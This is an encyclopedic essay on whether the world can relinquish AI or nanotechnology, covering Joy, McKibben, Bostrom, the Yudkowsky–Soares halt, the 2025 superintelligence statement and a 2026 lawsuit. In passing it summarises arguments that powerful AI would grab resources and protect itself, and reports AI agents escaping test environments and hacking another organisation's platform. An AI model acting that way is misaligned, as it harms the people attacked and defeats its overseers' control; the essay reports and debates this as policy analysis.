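# Relinquishing a technology: whether the world can decide never to develop AI or nanotechnology

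## What relinquishment means and which technologies are called catalytic

Relinquishment is a decision never to develop a technology, in the belief that the world is safer if nobody has it. Regulation is milder because it allows a technology to exist under certain conditions. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed relinquishing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in 2000, and the debate since then has mostly been about artificial intelligence (AI) and molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology would build products atom by atom with programmable machines, some of which might copy themselves. In AI, the worry is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), found that most writers reject broad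 relinquishment of AGI.

The idea of relinquishing technology is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in the province. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines were gaining ground daily, that more and more people spent their lives tending them, and that in time the machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this may be the earliest proposal of its kind.

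Butler may not have been serious in calling for war on machines. *Darwin Among the Machines Redux* (2017) describes a writer who pushed sensible-sounding ideas to absurd conclusions so slyly that readers could not be certain he was joking. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys all machines invented after a certain date to keep machines from evolving consciousness. Butler denied any wish to ridicule Darwin in the preface to the second edition, which leaves open how seriously he meant the war. In any case, he called for people to destroy machines they already owned, whereas relinquishment in the modern sense means deciding not to develop a technology in the first place.

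### The stages at which a technology can stop

How early depends on how one divides up the life of a technology. It has roughly five stages: (1) basic knowledge, the science that shows a thing to be possible; (2) applied research, the search for a way to do it; (3) a working prototype, which does it once; (4) production in quantity; and (5) mainstream deployment, meaning ordinary, lawful, widespread use. In nuclear power, scientists discovered fission in 1938, Enrico Fermi's group ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and power stations began to supply electricity in the 1950s. "Development" covers the middle stages, the research and engineering that make a technology work for the first time, and also later work to improve it.

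Governments have tried to intervene at every stage. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, about steering the order in which technologies arrive, collects many of these attempts and is the source of all the examples below.

| Stage | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | Governments tried to keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons | Secrecy proved impossible |
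| Applied research | From 1996 the United States barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos | Private funders and individual states paid for the work |
| Working prototype | Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep | The restriction appears to have held, with very little demand for the technology |
| Production | Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely at the urging of the dairy industry | The ban lasted six decades and then ended |
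| Mainstream deployment | The European Union restricted genetically modified (GM) organisms and products containing them | Their spread and development there remained strongly limited |

The stages are less distinct for some technologies than for others. Going from the first reactor to a national fleet of power stations takes years of construction, which outsiders can watch and governments can halt. Software has no such interval, because producing more of it only requires copying the program. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but according to Sandberg, the effort largely failed because algorithms and code were so portable. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that even if the first AGI were very expensive to develop, copies would be cheap and could spread quickly. A nanotechnological machine that builds copies of itself would also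 go from prototype to production with little delay. A policy that waits for the production stage may therefore come too late for either technology, which is one reason the debate about them focuses on development.

The main policies differ in where along this sequence they act, whom they bind and how long they are meant to last.

- Relinquishment stops a technology before anyone has a working prototype, and it has no end date. The bans on human reproductive cloning are the nearest example in present law.
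- A moratorium stops work until a set date or until some condition is met. In 1974 genetic engineers called for one on research they thought potentially dangerous, a precedent that Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) raises for AI researchers.
- Non-proliferation accepts that some parties have the technology and tries to keep it from the rest, usually by controlling materials and equipment at the production stage. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have them, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.
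- Regulation permits a technology on conditions, and can apply at any stage. A US law of 2006 did not outlaw online gambling, but it stopped American banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites.
- A ban on use leaves the knowledge, and sometimes the device, in existence and forbids people to employ it. A United Nations protocol of 1995 forbids its parties to use laser weapons designed to blind people.

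In practice these policies overlap. Regulation can almost eliminate an activity, as AI Impacts says it has with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. A ban on use can also discourage the earlier stages, since an army has little reason to pay for a weapon it is not allowed to use. The International Committee of the Red Cross praised the laser protocol because it came before any use on the battlefield, when production seemed imminent. Sandberg reports that interest in blinding weapons has stayed low since, although armed forces have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

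Relinquishment is hardest to distinguish from a moratorium. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a proposal by Weng and colleagues to ban AGI either permanently or until society has found a way to reconcile human values with those that robots would bring. The two versions would look the same at first, since both would shut the laboratories and have inspectors look for the same things. They differ in what would count as a reason to reopen. A moratorium amounts to relinquishment if nobody can say what would satisfy its condition for ending, or if no research could ever satisfy it.

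### Catalytic, dual-use and general-purpose technologies

In chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, and some reactions produce their own catalyst and so accelerate themselves. By analogy, a catalytic technology speeds up the development of many other technologies, and sometimes its own. The term is descriptive, and nobody in this debate is recognised as having coined it. The most similar terms come from writing about the singularity, a postulated period in which technological change becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. One definition in Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity* refers to "self-catalyzing" technological change. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) uses the term "Singularity-enabling technologies" and gives molecular nanotechnology and radical enhancement of the human brain as examples.

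A catalytic technology shortens the work of inventing things in general. Sandberg points out that telescopes had to wait for clear glass and the telegraph for electricity. Clear glass was a prerequisite for the telescope but was not catalytic, because it did not make invention in general any faster.

A catalytic technology speeds up the development of other technologies, which is different from being dual-use, or having both beneficial and destructive uses. Nuclear explosives are dual-use, at least in principle. American planners once proposed using them for enormous civil engineering works, under the name Project Plowshare. But owning a stock of nuclear explosives does not help a country invent better medicines or faster computers.

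The economists' term "general-purpose technology" is closer to "catalytic". It refers to a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. A reader's notes on *The Coming Wave*, a book about containing AI and synthetic biology, list AI and synthetic biology as the twenty-fourth and twenty-fifth general-purpose technologies in history. Both general-purpose and catalytic technologies lead to further inventions, but a strongly catalytic technology would do part of the designing or building itself. Electricity made the washing machine worth inventing, but an engineer still had to design it, at an engineer's speed. The difference is a matter of degree, and ordinary computers are already somewhat catalytic because they have long done calculations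 for engineers.

AI counts as catalytic because invention is intellectual work, and an AI that can do intellectual work can do it in any field, including AI research. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe several ways AI could speed up its own improvement. AI systems might design faster hardware, run on it, and so take less time to design the next generation. Or a system might create a more intelligent one, which would then do the same.

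They also explain why the early part of such a process could look harmless, using an argument similar to Amdahl's law in computing. If people must do a share *h* of the work of developing the next system, and machines do the rest in negligible time, the whole job can go at most 1/*h* times as fast as it would with people alone. The gain is at most twofold when *h* is one half but can be a hundredfold when *h* falls to one hundredth, so most of the acceleration comes when people hand over the last few tasks.

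Not everyone accepts that AI would keep accelerating its own improvement. Among the sceptics in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Drew McDermott objects that there are no good examples of algorithms that can be improved indefinitely. Hall argues that a single AI would do better to specialise and trade than to use its resources to improve itself, but allows that a community of AIs trading with one another might improve very fast. These objections apply only to runaway self-improvement. Even an AI that never improved itself would be catalytic if it shortened research in chemistry, medicine and engineering, because it would speed up other technologies.

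Molecular nanotechnology is called catalytic because it could speed up the making of things, whereas AI could speed up their invention. A machine that could build almost any object from a digital description would shorten the time between a design and a finished device throughout engineering, and it could also build parts for its successors. Nobody has built such a machine, so its catalytic effect is a prediction. The two technologies might also catalyse each other. Goertzel and Pitt expect that a benevolent, superhuman AGI could advance molecular manufacturing enough to virtually end material scarcity. If they are right, a world that gave up nanotechnology but kept developing AI might only postpone nanotechnology.

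Human cloning and GM foods are not catalytic, because neither helps a country develop other technologies faster. A cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other child, and would then invent things no faster than anyone else. Insect-resistant maize only improves the maize harvest. However, the laboratory methods behind GM crops, which read and alter genes, do speed up research across biology, and *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) lists synthetic biology with AI and nanotechnology among the technologies that could run amok. Genetic engineering as a method is therefore at least partly catalytic, and no country has given it up.

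### The claim that relinquishment is infeasible

The usual objection to relinquishment is that societies can sometimes keep a technology out of everyday use but cannot prevent its development, especially when the technology is catalytic. According to this objection, whoever gives up the technology leaves it to rivals, and no government, company or international body can make all of those rivals give it up too.

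This claim is both that development is harder to stop than use and that no actor can make everyone stop. Goertzel illustrates the second part by predicting that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an economic and political opportunity rather than an example to follow.

Sandberg reads the record as showing that research and commercialisation are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves, which makes it less obvious that development is the harder thing to stop. Researchers mostly work in the open, in organisations that try to obey the law, and depend on grants and reputation. Recreational drugs are the clearest case. Illegal production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition, while scientific research on the drugs fell drastically and has only recently begun to recover, for psychedelics.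 Smugglers and illicit chemists kept innovating, so the ban suppressed only the lawful research.

The two parts can also fail separately. Every government might be able to close its own laboratories within a week, but each might still refuse to go first. Or all governments might agree and sincerely enforce the agreement, but a small group with cheap equipment might finish the work anyway. Treaties and inspections address the first problem. They help with the second only if inspectors can find the group.

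## The case for giving up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy expected strong resistance to relinquishment but argued for it because he thought every alternative was worse. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and software he wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*, he traced his alarm to autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would merge with robots. Until then Joy had thought sentient robots were science fiction.

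### Joy's argument from self-replication

Joy started from the fact that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Engineered organisms already reproduce. A molecular assembler, the programmable machine at the centre of molecular nanotechnology, could build more assemblers, and an intelligent robot could build evolved copies of itself. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst bring down a network. In the physical world it could do far more damage. His extreme example was from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had described artificial bacteria that could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists call this the "gray goo" problem.

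Joy also thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let a small group or a single person cause mass destruction, because they would require knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require rare materials and information that governments guard closely, and biological and chemical weapons programmes have usually been large. In genetics, he worried most about a plague, released on purpose or by accident. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years, and Joy remarked that we were lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

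Governments had built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under competitive pressure. The companies advanced in small steps that each looked sensible, and Joy warned that the dangerous step might not stand out from the others and might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had. He also thought that such work is hard to stop once it has momentum. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, began out of fear that Hitler would get one first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists suggested stopping, but the first test was nearly ready and the project continued.

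Two of Joy's expectations have not come true so far. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but more than 26 years later nobody has built one. He also expected dangerous work to need no large facilities, but the most capable AI systems come from a few companies with enormous data centres. His fear of lone individuals therefore fits engineered viruses, or copies of a finished AI system, better than it fits the development of new AI systems. This makes his policy more practical for AI, since a government can find a data centre more easily than it can find a person working alone.

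Joy also considered two alternatives to giving up the technologies. Some people proposed colonising space before disaster struck. He asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and suspected that the colonists would bring the danger with them. Others proposed building shields. Drexler wanted a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought nobody could build adequate shields of any kind in the time available, and that the research needed to build them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

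Joy's essay gives weak support for its claim that relinquishment is the "only realistic alternative". The claim holds only if defence fails, and his evidence that it would fail was mostly an analogy with missile defence. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed plans for a national shield against Soviet missiles as nonsense, because even local defences would let a few percent of the missiles through. But some defences, such as vaccines, work without creating a worse danger.

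### What Joy wanted to give up, and how he would check

Joy wanted to limit the development of technologies "that are too dangerous" by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", rather than abandon all three fields. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He did not list which experiments to forbid. He thought people could decide what to relinquish only after agreeing on what they wanted and where they were headed.

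Limiting knowledge goes further than most bans because it restricts basic science, the stage at which governments failed to keep the secrets of nuclear weapons. Joy knew he was challenging a basic value of modern society, but he argued that even open access to knowledge needs re-examination if it puts everyone in danger of extinction.

Joy thought verification was difficult but possible, and harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been a fairly easy case, because military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. Military and commercial uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are not separate in this way. Joy therefore called for a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks online as well as in physical facilities.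 Companies would have to reveal much of what they were doing, and he suggested new protections for intellectual property to make that acceptable. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

Biological weapons were a poor model in one respect, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a different objection from the sociologist James Hughes. Countries that gave up biological weapons kept peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine development, and Hughes thinks it would have been wrong to give that up. These countries could give up only the weapons because they could distinguish them from peaceful work. AGI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work, so by Joy's own account of verification it would be among the hardest things to check.

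### McKibben's argument that people have enough

Towards the end of his essay, Joy also said that people's material needs are limited, and cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the pursuit of knowledge is the key to happiness. The environmental writer Bill McKibben devoted a book to this idea. In *Enough* (2003), which is mainly about genetic engineering, he argued that a society can decide it has enough technology and stop there.

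McKibben's argument depends much less than Joy's on how likely a catastrophe is. If people already have most of what makes a life good, a powerful new technology offers them little, and even a modest danger is reason enough to refuse it. But people disagree about whether they have enough. A healthy person in a rich country may well think they do, but someone with an incurable disease will not.

McKibben also had to show that societies can give up a technology, and he offered five precedents. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply briefly to each.

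| McKibben's precedent | Sotala and Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|
| China gave up seafaring in the 1400s | China now has a navy |
| Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s | Japan took part in the Second World War |
| Western countries abandoned DDT, an insecticide | DDT has reasonable alternatives, and AGI probably does not |
| Western countries abandoned CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | CFCs also have reasonable alternatives |
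| Western countries abandoned GM crops | Farmers in the United States grow them widely |

The replies about China and Japan show only that neither decision was permanent. The Second World War came about three centuries after Japan's supposed renunciation of the gun, and many people who want a halt to AI would be satisfied if it lasted even one century. A better objection is that both countries gave up less than short accounts of these cases suggest. The Ming court ended the great ocean voyages of the admiral Zheng He in the 1430s, but Chinese merchants went on trading by sea, often illegally. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted the making of guns, but their forces kept some and farmers used them against animals that damaged crops. This policy was workable while Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within decades Japan had a modern army.

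The reply about DDT and CFCs is stronger because it explains why those bans succeeded. People give up a technology more readily when a substitute exists. Whether AGI has a substitute depends on what people want it for. More specialised AI might help find new medicines, for example, but it would not replace nearly all human labour.

None of the five precedents is an example of relinquishment in the strict sense, because in each case people already had the technology and had seen what it did before some of them stopped using it.

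Other writers in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey favoured a ban because they feared war. Annas and colleagues argued that genetic engineering of humans would eventually set unmodified people against engineered "posthumans", and wanted to prohibit both cloning and inheritable modifications. Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build AGI at all. This is an awkward argument for a ban, because enforcing one against determined builders could start the same war. Berglas proposed the strictest hardware controls, under which governments would outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but has since decided that such restrictions would not work.

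### Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed halt

Since 2025, the best-known proposals have focused on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

A powerful AI could be dangerous without being hostile. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of the basic argument, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a system can usually do more towards its goal if it keeps running. A powerful AI would therefore tend to acquire resources and protect itself, whatever its goal was. Nobody knows how to specify human values completely enough to make such behaviour safe. An AI that was indifferent to people could use up what they need to live.

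In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt that most people would hardly notice. ChatGPT, similar systems and self-driving cars would remain available. Work on medical AI could continue under supervision as long as it avoided "dangerous generality". Governments would make sure that nobody used AI chips to develop more capable systems. The better inspectors were at recognising dangerous work, the more harmless work governments could allow. Yudkowsky and Soares would also build kill switches into AI chips and prepare large data centres for emergency shutdown, though they admit that this would not be enough by itself, since there might be no warning.

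They are not against technology in general. They think the United States regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power far too strictly, and they cite this as evidence that people can hold a technology back. They argue that it would be absurd to leave superintelligence unregulated when every American state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. The comparison is only partly convincing, because most of these rules govern how people within one country sell or use something that already exists. Drug approval is a closer parallel because it affects development, but a drug company that gives up on a medicine does not fear that a rival's version will give another country military dominance.

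Yudkowsky and Soares want a moratorium, not relinquishment. They set no end date, but they would let humanity build superintelligence and have its benefits if someone found a way to do it without killing everyone.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, released a similar demand on 22 October 2025. The signatories of its Statement on Superintelligence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want the prohibition to stay until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it, according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

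The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Polling also favored the campaign. According to a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the launch, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These answers show that people are worried, but not how much growth or medical progress they would give up for a halt.

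One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the demand a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that an open letter had sought in 2023. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium, which is more accurate because the signatories specify what would end it. But their conditions are hard to meet. The public could refuse even a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe, which would allow McKibben's kind of refusal. The statement also names nobody to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. If a large minority of them never agreed, the moratorium would become relinquishment without anyone having decided on it.

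### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop the leading AI companies from building more capable systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. It begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and hacked into another organisation's online platform. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable", as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants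 to freeze new models* (2026).

One of the plaintiffs' two main requests, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), is for the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other is to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, which would limit how much AI speeds up its own development.

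This is closer to relinquishment than the other two proposals, because the reported requests have no end date and no condition for starting again. But courts can change an injunction when circumstances change, and this one would bind only five groups of developers, so their competitors could continue.

The plaintiffs may also find it hard to win. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers their evidence of safety problems substantial but doubts that it justifies so broad an order. Companies may be able to control their AI systems even if they don't fully understand them. Nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but regulators allow both because people can test them and manage the risks. The comparison is weaker for a system that can escape its test environment.

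Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled by 13 November, and describes two other cases. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said afterwards that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. In the other case, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit illegally agreed to slow AI development. Companies could therefore face lawsuits for continuing to develop AI or for agreeing to slow down.

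### Weighing a loss that cannot be undone

The arguments from catastrophe share the rule that the benefits given up should count for less when the possible loss is total and irreversible. Joy presents this as common sense. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody can enjoy the benefits of superintelligence if it kills everyone.

Suppose that developing a technology has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe with a loss of size *L*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Development is worth the risk only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*. If *p* is 25%, the benefit has to be more than a third as large as the loss. A useful technology could easily pass that test if the worst outcome were a recession, but passing would be much harder if the worst outcome were the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations.

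The rule needs a limit, or it would forbid any technology for which someone could imagine a fatal accident. Joy's essay recounts that before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Supporters of a halt to AI believe its risk is thousands of times greater, so for them the argument is mostly about the size of *p*. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction, though such figures are judgements rather than measurements.

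The rule also supports a moratorium better than it supports relinquishment. A moratorium only postpones the benefits, whereas a catastrophe is permanent. Someone who wants to give up a technology permanently must also argue either that no amount of research could make it safe or, as McKibben thought, that people can do without it.

One reply is that forgoing a technology can also kill people. Joy himself expected genetic engineering to provide treatments for most diseases, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and only people alive today count, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75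 percentage points. If future generations count as well, a much smaller reduction would be enough, because extinction, unlike a delay, would prevent them from ever living.

The reply is more serious if the missing technology would have prevented some other extinction. Developing the technology and giving it up could then each lead to a total and irreversible loss, and the rule would not settle which to choose. Natural disasters are too rare to make much difference over a few decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that imply a less than 0.1% chance of an asteroid threatening civilisation in the next hundred years. Engineered plagues are a greater worry, because vaccines against them would come from the same biology that Joy feared. Yudkowsky and Soares's exception for medical AI would help preserve such defences, but only if regulators could tell a medical system from the general ones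 they were trying to stop.

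## The case that relinquishment cannot work

Many people who share Joy's fears reject his remedy. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed that engineered plagues, self-copying nanomachines and AI might each cause an apocalypse, but thought that bans on them "cannot and will not be implemented". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought it misguided to assign less than a 25% chance to a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently cripples its potential, but he also thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential.

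Pieced together from several critics, the argument has four premises.

1. **Many actors can build the technology.** Like Joy, Bostrom thought that nanotechnology would need no rare materials or large factories.
2. **Each of them gains by building it.** The philosopher Max More, who answered Joy within weeks in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised massive benefits as well as military power.
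3. **One breach may be enough.** Imperfect enforcement may be all that the world needs against chemicals that destroy ozone, Bostrom allowed, because a little smuggling does little damage. But a single release of nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be terminal, so a ban on those would have to be "100% watertight".
4. **Nobody can compel them all.** Even if most countries outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology, Bostrom doubted that anyone would be safer if less scrupulous countries went ahead. Hold-outs might also bargain so hard that the others could not buy their consent, even if a universal treaty would benefit everybody.

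If all four are true, somebody will eventually build the technology no matter what everyone else decides, and that may be enough to cause the disaster.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue from history. They know of no general, multi-use technology like AGI that the world has permanently given up, and they see no theoretical reason to expect a first case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly anyone has tried to give one up. No group of governments ever set out to ban electricity or the steam engine worldwide, so the spread of those technologies does not show whether such a ban would have failed. It is also impossible to show that a ban is permanent while people could still break it.

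The premise about compulsion is the least settled of the four, and Bostrom made an exception to it. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built a molecular assembler, that dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defences against them, and that other laboratories were close behind. In that case, he argued, responsible nations should restrict the use of assemblers until defences were ready, put pressure on any country that refused to join and, if persuasion failed, use force. So he thought states could compel a hold-out in an emergency, at least for a while. The consequences could be terrible. Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Miller's suggestion that a country losing a race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected to lose most of its own population in the retaliation.

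### Research that moves abroad and research for defence

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. Sandberg recounts that the same worry led individual American states to step in and fund embryonic stem cell research. But outlawing a technology does more than move it, because scientists who relocate lose time, colleagues and equipment, and they need somewhere to go. If every country with the necessary money and expertise joined a ban, those who wanted to continue would have to start again in a place that lacked both.

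Hughes also thought that countries need to study dangerous technologies to defend themselves. After the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes. A complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would have blocked research on vaccines and detectors, and left countries that complied exposed to those that cheated. Hughes expected any comprehensive ban on nanotechnology or robotics to have similar effects.

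The Soviet programme shows that a treaty without inspectors invites cheating. It does not show that a country must build a weapon to defend against it, since the convention allowed defensive research and the United States did some. Hughes's point is much stronger where defence and attack require the same device. If only nanomachines can stop nanomachines, a country that gives up nanotechnology cannot defend itself against them.

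Instead of relinquishment, Hughes wanted international agencies that could inspect military and commercial laboratories and punish violations with anything from economic sanctions to military force. Such agencies would need nearly as much power over governments as a ban would, and he thought bans impossible in large part because that power is lacking. He admitted that his own proposal might sound as quixotic as abolition. But countries could keep the benefits of the technology, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a ban.

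### The technological completion conjecture

A more abstract argument is that any ban can only delay a technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called this idea the technological completion conjecture. Under the conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

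The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying or editing genes, rather than particular machines. This makes it more plausible, because there is usually more than one way to get a capability. If governments block the direct route, researchers may find an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the blocked route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. In this view, funding decisions and bans affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

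Sandberg gives examples of ideas that people carried out long after they were first proposed. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine lifted by a screw some four centuries before helicopters flew. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and engineers built most of one of his machines in 1991. But we know of these ideas because somebody eventually carried them out or still remembers them, so we cannot infer from them how many others people dropped for good. The Babbage case also supports the opposing view, that relinquishment can work. Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough, so a machine that people knew about and could probably have built went unbuilt for well over a century.

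Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop something important and never do so, even though research in general continued. Supporters of relinquishment hope to bring about the second possibility, so citing the conjecture as proof that they must fail assumes the conclusion. Sandberg even treats the conjecture as a reason for countries to coordinate, since some of the technologies that will arrive if it is true could end the world.

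The conjecture also sets no date, so it would still be true if a ban delayed AGI until the year 3000. Obtaining a capability does not mean using it, as Bostrom pointed out, so even if the conjecture is true, it does not rule out bans on use.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, the world will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything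 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world is organised now. It has three features.

- Governments cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
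- No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom illustrated the danger with an alternative history in which Szilard also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have guessed at the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it independently.

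The materials for a real nuclear bomb are very hard to produce. Bostrom's story shows that a ban is hopeless when the technology needs only an idea and some household materials, but it is weak evidence that a ban would fail when the technology needs a factory.

Bostrom listed four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. He thought relinquishment in its general form "exceedingly unpromising" because it would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere, which he considered unrealistic. Even if it succeeded, he thought the result would be an existential catastrophe, which he called permanent stagnation, because humanity would never achieve most of its potential.

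This objection applies to giving up technology as a whole, which Joy did not propose. Bostrom was much more favorable to limited curtailment. For example, he thought it sensible to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller, cheaper process would make it easier to build bombs in secret, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also thought a short delay could help even if every bad technology would inevitably arrive, particularly if people used it to develop protective technologies first.

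The policing and governance that Bostrom preferred would make relinquishment easier. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for signs of forbidden activity. A government with that much information could enforce bans on both AI research and homemade bombs. His case against relinquishment therefore depends on the world staying semi-anarchic, which many people would prefer to such surveillance. Max More thought that adding coercion to Joy's plan would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

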